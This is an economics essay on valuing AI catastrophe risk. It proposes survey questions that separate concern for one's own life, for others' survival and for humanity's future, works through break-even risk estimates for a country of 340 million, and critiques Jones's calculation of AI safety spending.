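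Concern for other people's survival doesn't explain the refusal either, because the others would also get 20 more years, so that concern raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Concern for humanity's future could explain it, but only if she valued that future at about 48 times the rest of her own life and expected AI to bring future people no benefit. Other explanations seem more likely for many respondents. They may not believe in the promised benefits, or they may be answering as citizens who think that nobody should be allowed to take such a gamble. Catastrophe also needn't mean that everybody dies, and Noetel gives nuclear strikes and biological weapons as examples.

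The headline figure of 4,000 comes from comparing expert forecasts of AI risk with the safety of commercial flights. Noetel describes the risk from AI as equivalent to five airliners crashing every day. This turns a small chance of one enormous catastrophe into a steady death toll, which is reasonable for people who regard the two as equally bad, but Jones noted that many people don't.

Other recent surveys ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, or how much it matters to them. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. This doesn't show that people would tolerate the risk, because a voter may put the cost of living first and still be willing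 to pay a lot for AI safety.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. They asked how likely AI was to cause "extinction or severe disempowerment", how confident people were in their estimates, and how high a priority the problem should be. People who go to such a talk are not typical, and because one question covered both extinction and disempowerment, we can't tell which of the two they feared.

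The large payments in the economic literature come from models. Growiec and Prettner, for example, calculate that the planner in their model would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. None of the three surveys asked about a payment that could be compared with this, and none separated a person's own death from other people's deaths or from the end of humanity.

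### Questions that would separate the three

A better survey would hold the risk constant and change only who is in danger. The following six questions all use a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is small enough for people to name a payment they could afford.

| Question | What the answer measures |
|---|---|
| 1. You have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from something that threatens nobody else. What is the most you would pay to remove it? | The value of your own life |
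| 2. Everyone else in the world has that chance, each of them separately, and you are safe. What is the most you would pay to remove their risk, if it cost them nothing? | Concern for others' survival |
| 3. Instead of removing their risk, a programme would give each of them the money they would pay to be rid of it. What is the most you would pay for this programme? | Concern for others' money |
| 4. Everyone, including you, has that chance separately, so about 800,000 people would die. Every household would pay the same share of its income to remove the risk. What is the largest share you would accept? | Everyone's survival, allowing for everyone's costs |
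| 5. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone in the world dies together this year. Every household would pay the same share of its income to remove it. What is the largest share you would accept? | The same, plus the end of humanity |
| 6. Nobody now alive is in danger, but there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity dies out once they have all died naturally. Every household would pay the same share of its income to remove it. What is the largest share you would accept? | Humanity's future alone |

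Questions 2 and 3 show what kind of altruist a person is. A pure altruist gives the same answer to both, because the recipients themselves would be equally happy with the safety or the money. If a, b and c are the answers to questions 1, 2 and 3, the safety multiplier is

(a + b) / (a + c).

Suppose an average person answers $1,000, $600 and $200. The multiplier is then $1,600 / $1,200, or 1.33, so the answer to question 4 should be worth about $1,330. If it is much lower, people may be underestimating how much others value safety, as the Danes did. To reduce this problem, the researcher could tell people in questions 4 to 6 to assume that others value safety as much as they do.

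Suppose the answers to questions 5 and 6 are worth $2,000 and $500. People would then pay about $670 more to prevent one shared catastrophe than to prevent the same expected number of separate deaths. Concern for humanity's future accounts for $500 of this. The other $170 reflects an extra dislike of everyone dying together. The researcher could ask whether people feel this dislike for their own sake.

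The answers to these questions don't depend on how dangerous people expect AI to be. A further question can specify both the risk and the benefits of AI and ask whether people would accept that risk. The answers would also show whether people would pay more to avoid dying because of AI than to avoid dying of something else.

Question 2 is the least reliable, because people can't easily imagine eight billion strangers. The researcher could ask some respondents about ten strangers instead, and others about a town or a country. If the payments barely rise with the number of people, respondents are probably paying for the satisfaction of helping, and the researcher shouldn't treat the amount as a value per life. Question 3 has the same problem, so the errors may partly cancel in the multiplier.

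Each question should go to a different group of respondents, since people who have just named a price for their own life will probably base their next answer on it. This makes the survey expensive. With 200 people answering each version, the Danish estimates had margins of error between 12% and 27%, even though each person made ten choices. A multiplier combines three such estimates, so a survey with groups of that size couldn't reliably distinguish a multiplier of 1.2 from one of 1. Halving the margins would take about 800 people for each question, or nearly 5,000 in all.

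## Working a national estimate from start to finish

The example country has 340 million people, about as many as the United States. Each person would gain $150,000 from AI and values their own life at $10 million. The $10 million is close to the official American figures, but the $150,000 is an unmeasured assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so every break-even risk below is an illustration.

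### Who is in the sum, and what they could gain and lose

The analyst first lists the people whose welfare counts, which here means only those now living in the country, including children. Shulman and Thornley use the same group when they count the American lives that safety spending would save. They see a case for counting foreigners too, and point out that the Biden administration included harm to people abroad in its estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide.

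Adding foreigners changes the answer only if their gains relative to the value of their lives differ from Americans'. Suppose the other 7.9 billion people in the world would gain $10,000 each and value their lives at $2 million, which gives them a break-even risk of 0.5%. The break-even risk for the whole world is then 0.68%. An analyst who leaves foreigners out should not count them on one side only, for example by adding what Americans would pay to save foreign lives while ignoring what foreigners would gain.

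Counting only private gains and losses, the country would gain $51 trillion from AI and lose $3.4 quadrillion in a catastrophe that killed everybody, so it breaks even at a 1.5% risk of catastrophe. If the whole gain is extra income, it raises each person's consumption by about 9% for life (assuming, as before, that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption). With risk aversion of 2, the later dollars of that gain are worth less than the first ones, and people collect the gain only if they survive, so the exact break-even risk is slightly lower, at 1.36%. The 1.5% figure is close enough for comparing ways of counting concern for others.

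### Sorting people's concern for others

The analyst then sorts people's concern by its object, because the object determines which side of the comparison it belongs on.

| Concern for others | Gain counted per person | Loss counted per person | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (private values only) | $150,000 | $10 million | 1.5% |
| Pure altruism, with everyone else together counting as much as oneself | $300,000 | $20 million | 1.5% |
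| Safety multiplier of 2 | $150,000 | $20 million | 0.75% |
| Safety multiplier of 3 | $150,000 | $30 million | 0.5% |
| Safety multiplier of 5 | $150,000 | $50 million | 0.3% |
| Concern for humanity's future, worth one further life value per person | $150,000 | $20 million | 0.75% |

Anyone who uses one of the safety multipliers needs evidence that people care more about others' survival than about others' incomes. Most surveys of ordinary risks imply multipliers between about a third and 3. In the North Carolina survey that Bergstrom describes, people would pay about five times as much to protect everyone in the state as to protect themselves. That fits a multiplier of 5 only if they gave no weight to other people's money. A multiplier of a third would raise the break-even risk to 4.5%.

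The multiplier also applies to any gain that comes from longer lives. Suppose $50,000 of each person's gain comes from better health. With a multiplier of 2, the total gain becomes $200,000 and the break-even risk is 1% instead of 0.75%. With a multiplier of 5, the break-even risk is 0.7% instead of 0.3%. It can't fall below 0.5%, the ratio of the health gain to the value of a life, however large the multiplier is.

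### Taking out the family and putting in the future

A value of life estimated from wages or household purchases may already include a spouse's concern. Suppose that $3 million of the $10 million comes from the spouse, and that the multiplier of 2 comes from a survey that also covered concern for relatives. Multiplying then counts the spouse's $3 million twice. Removing it from the person's own value leaves $7 million, plus $10 million for other people's concern, so the loss is $17 million and the break-even risk rises from 0.75% to 0.88%. If the $3 million is grief, which nobody would survive to feel, it should come out of both amounts. The loss is then $14 million and the break-even risk is 1.07%.

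Since the list contains only living people, their concern for future people should be counted once in the sum. In the table it is worth $10 million per person.

This figure should come from a survey question in which everybody pays. Suppose a pure altruist, who cares as much about everyone else's money combined as about her own, would pay $1,000 by herself to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity dies out after her death. If everyone had to pay the same tax, she would count the others' payments as a loss equal to her own, so she would accept only $500. Dividing $500 by the 1-in-10,000 risk puts her concern for the future at $5 million in the sum, which makes the break-even risk 1% instead of 0.75%.

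### When the multiplier may already include the future

An analyst who uses both a safety multiplier and a term for the future has to decide whether they overlap. If the multiplier comes from a survey that asks what people would pay to protect everyone from extinction, it already includes some concern for the future, because some respondents will have been thinking of their grandchildren's grandchildren. A multiplier from a survey about road accidents can't include that concern, because no road accident threatens humanity's survival.

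| Safety multiplier | Multiplier already includes the future | Future added separately | Future added, then multiplied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75% | 0.5% | 0.375% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.375% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The last column is almost always a mistake. It would be right only if A cared about C's survival and C's wish for humanity to continue, but not about C's income. If A respects C's wishes about the future, she presumably also respects C's wishes about money, and then there is little reason to use a multiplier.

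Partial overlap is likely in practice. If half of the $10 million is already counted in a multiplier of 2, the loss is $25 million and the break-even risk is 0.6%. An analyst who doesn't know the overlap can report a range of 0.5% to 0.75%.

### Changing the assumptions

Some of the other inputs affect the estimate more than concern for others does. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with the future added separately in the last column.

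| Change | Private values | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 2 plus the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.5% |
| Gain of $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| Gain of $500,000 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Life valued at $7 million | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.63% |
| Life valued at $14.2 million | 1.1% | 0.53% | 0.39% |
| Catastrophe kills five people in nine | 2.7% | 1.35% | 1.35% |
| Catastrophe comes in 50 years, when living people have $2 million of life each left to lose | 7.5% | 3.75% | 1.1% |

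If four in nine people survive, humanity goes on, so the estimate doesn't include the loss of humanity's future. That loss makes up most of the estimate when the catastrophe is 50 years away, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by then and private values reflect little of the loss. Growiec and Prettner find a similar effect of timing. Their planner tolerates a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, but a risk of about 1.24% that AI turns against humanity after 50 years (assuming a further 0.003% risk of immediate extinction).

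The gain from AI is the most important input and the least certain, and it depends heavily on risk aversion. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts an extinction risk of 45% if risk aversion is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. Raising risk aversion from 1.5 to 2 therefore lowers the tolerated risk more than 200-fold, while a safety multiplier of 5 lowers it fivefold. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their formula uses one number for both people's willingness to shift spending over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, and that nobody knows whether the two are linked.

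Whether concern for others affects the decision depends on how dangerous AI is. If the danger is 5%, the lower of the medians in the survey of AI researchers, the example country should refuse AI on private values alone. If it is 0.1%, the country should accept AI under every treatment in the first two tables. The choice of treatment can change the answer only if the danger is between roughly 0.15% and 1.5%.

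### Signs of a double count

Double counting rarely shows in the final percentage, but it leaves traces in the calculation.

**The total grows with the number of onlookers.** If the country had twice as many identical people, both its gains and its losses should double. Shulman and Thornley's estimate meets this condition because it values each life once. They calculate that reducing the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 181,500 American lives on average. With twice as many Americans, there would be twice as many lives to save and twice as many taxpayers to pay for it.

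By contrast, if each person gives every stranger's safety a weight of one in a million and the analyst ignores strangers' gains, the break-even risk is 0.0044% in a country of 340 million and 0.21% in a country of six million, even though the people in the two countries are exactly alike. This difference would be correct if people cared about one another's survival but not one another's gains, so it doesn't prove a mistake.

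A multiplier is too high if it implies payments larger than people could make. Jones's $100,000 for removing a 1% risk is more than a year's GDP per head, but people can spread the payment over many years. Forty years of average American consumption, at $56,000 a year, comes to $2.2 million. The multiplier of 341 that follows from a weight of one in a million would raise the payment to $34 million. At a 1% risk, any multiplier above about 22 implies payments that people couldn't make even if they gave up everything else. If the private payment alone is already impossible, the error comes before the multiplier, usually from applying a rate measured on tiny risks to a large one.

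An estimate can wrongly include concern for other people's deaths but not for their gains. An analyst can check for this error by setting the risk to zero. If AI were perfectly safe, a purely altruistic person would still be pleased that 340 million others were $150,000 better off. If the sum no longer includes any concern for others, the analyst has counted that concern only for their deaths. The same test works for Bergstrom's Alice and Bob, who can ask how each would feel about the other's rent if the extra rooms were useless.

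Adding living people's concern for future generations to a national estimate counts those generations twice if the estimate already includes their welfare. This can be hard to see, because future people often enter through the discount rate or the length of the calculation. Growiec and Prettner's planner, for example, adds up welfare forever. At a discount rate of 3%, about 30% of the total comes more than 40 years from now, and much of that belongs to people not yet born. Growiec and Prettner also explain that the discount rate can be read as already reduced for population growth. A rate of 3% might stand for 4% in a population growing by 1% a year, in which case the total also gives weight to the growing number of people.

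### Checking a published calculation

The same questions can test somebody else's estimate. The table applies them to Jones's calculation of how much to spend on making AI safer.

| Question | Jones's calculation |
|---|---|
| What is the decision? | How much to spend on safety, assuming that AI arrives anyway. The gains from AI therefore don't belong in the comparison, except as part of what people lose by dying. |
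| Who is in the sum? | Living Americans, represented by one person of about 40. |
| What does the value of life include? | The official $10 million, which comes mostly from wages and so reflects people's own safety and perhaps some family concern. |
| Does concern for other living people appear, and on which side? | On neither side. This is right for pure altruists and too low for people who care mainly about others' survival. |
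| Does the family enter twice? | No, because there is no separate family term. |
| Do future people enter twice? | No. The baseline leaves them out, and one variant includes them once. |
| Does the total grow with onlookers? | No. More people means more money for safety, but the value of each life stays the same. |
| Are the payments affordable and worth what they buy? | Affordable, but worth much less than they cost. |

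The calculation handles concern for others well. Its representative agent cares only about herself, but she chooses a payment that everybody makes and that protects everybody. A selfish person choosing only her own payment would give almost nothing, since one person's money hardly changes the risk. The number of people therefore enters the calculation once, in the total they raise.

The last check finds a problem unrelated to altruism. In the March 2025 version, Jones's baseline recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 a person in total. By his figures, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. He also calculates that removing all avoidable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but the recommended spending totals 158%.

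The likely cause is that the model's equation weighs ten years of payments against the value of life as if they lasted only one. His introduction avoids this mistake by spreading the $100,000 over the years before the risk arrives. As a cross-check, the baseline assumptions imply that spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, would remove half of the avoidable risk. That is a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a person.

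Charging for all ten years in the same equation gives very different results.

| Concern for others | Best spending, Jones's equation | Best spending, charging for all ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| Safety multiplier of 2 | 23.2% | 0 |
| One future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| Both, without overlap | 31.9% | 7.6% |

In the first column, concern for others changes the size of an already enormous budget, while in the second it determines whether any spending is worthwhile. If the calculation includes a safety multiplier but leaves out future generations, spending is worthwhile only when the multiplier exceeds about 2.4.

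The corrected figure of zero depends heavily on Jones's other assumptions. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 1%, the best level of spending would be 8.3% of GDP even on private values. Safety spending may also work better than he assumes. His baseline implies that $400 billion would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion programme to lower it by at least 0.055 points, though their programme covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

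Stanford GSB (2026) reports Jones's more modest claim that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, to reduce AI risk. Over ten years this would cost each American about $9,100. Counting only the value people place on their own survival, it would be worth paying if it lowered their risk of death by 0.09 percentage points. If Shulman and Thornley are right, the first $400 billion, about an eighth of the total, would achieve more than half of that reduction.
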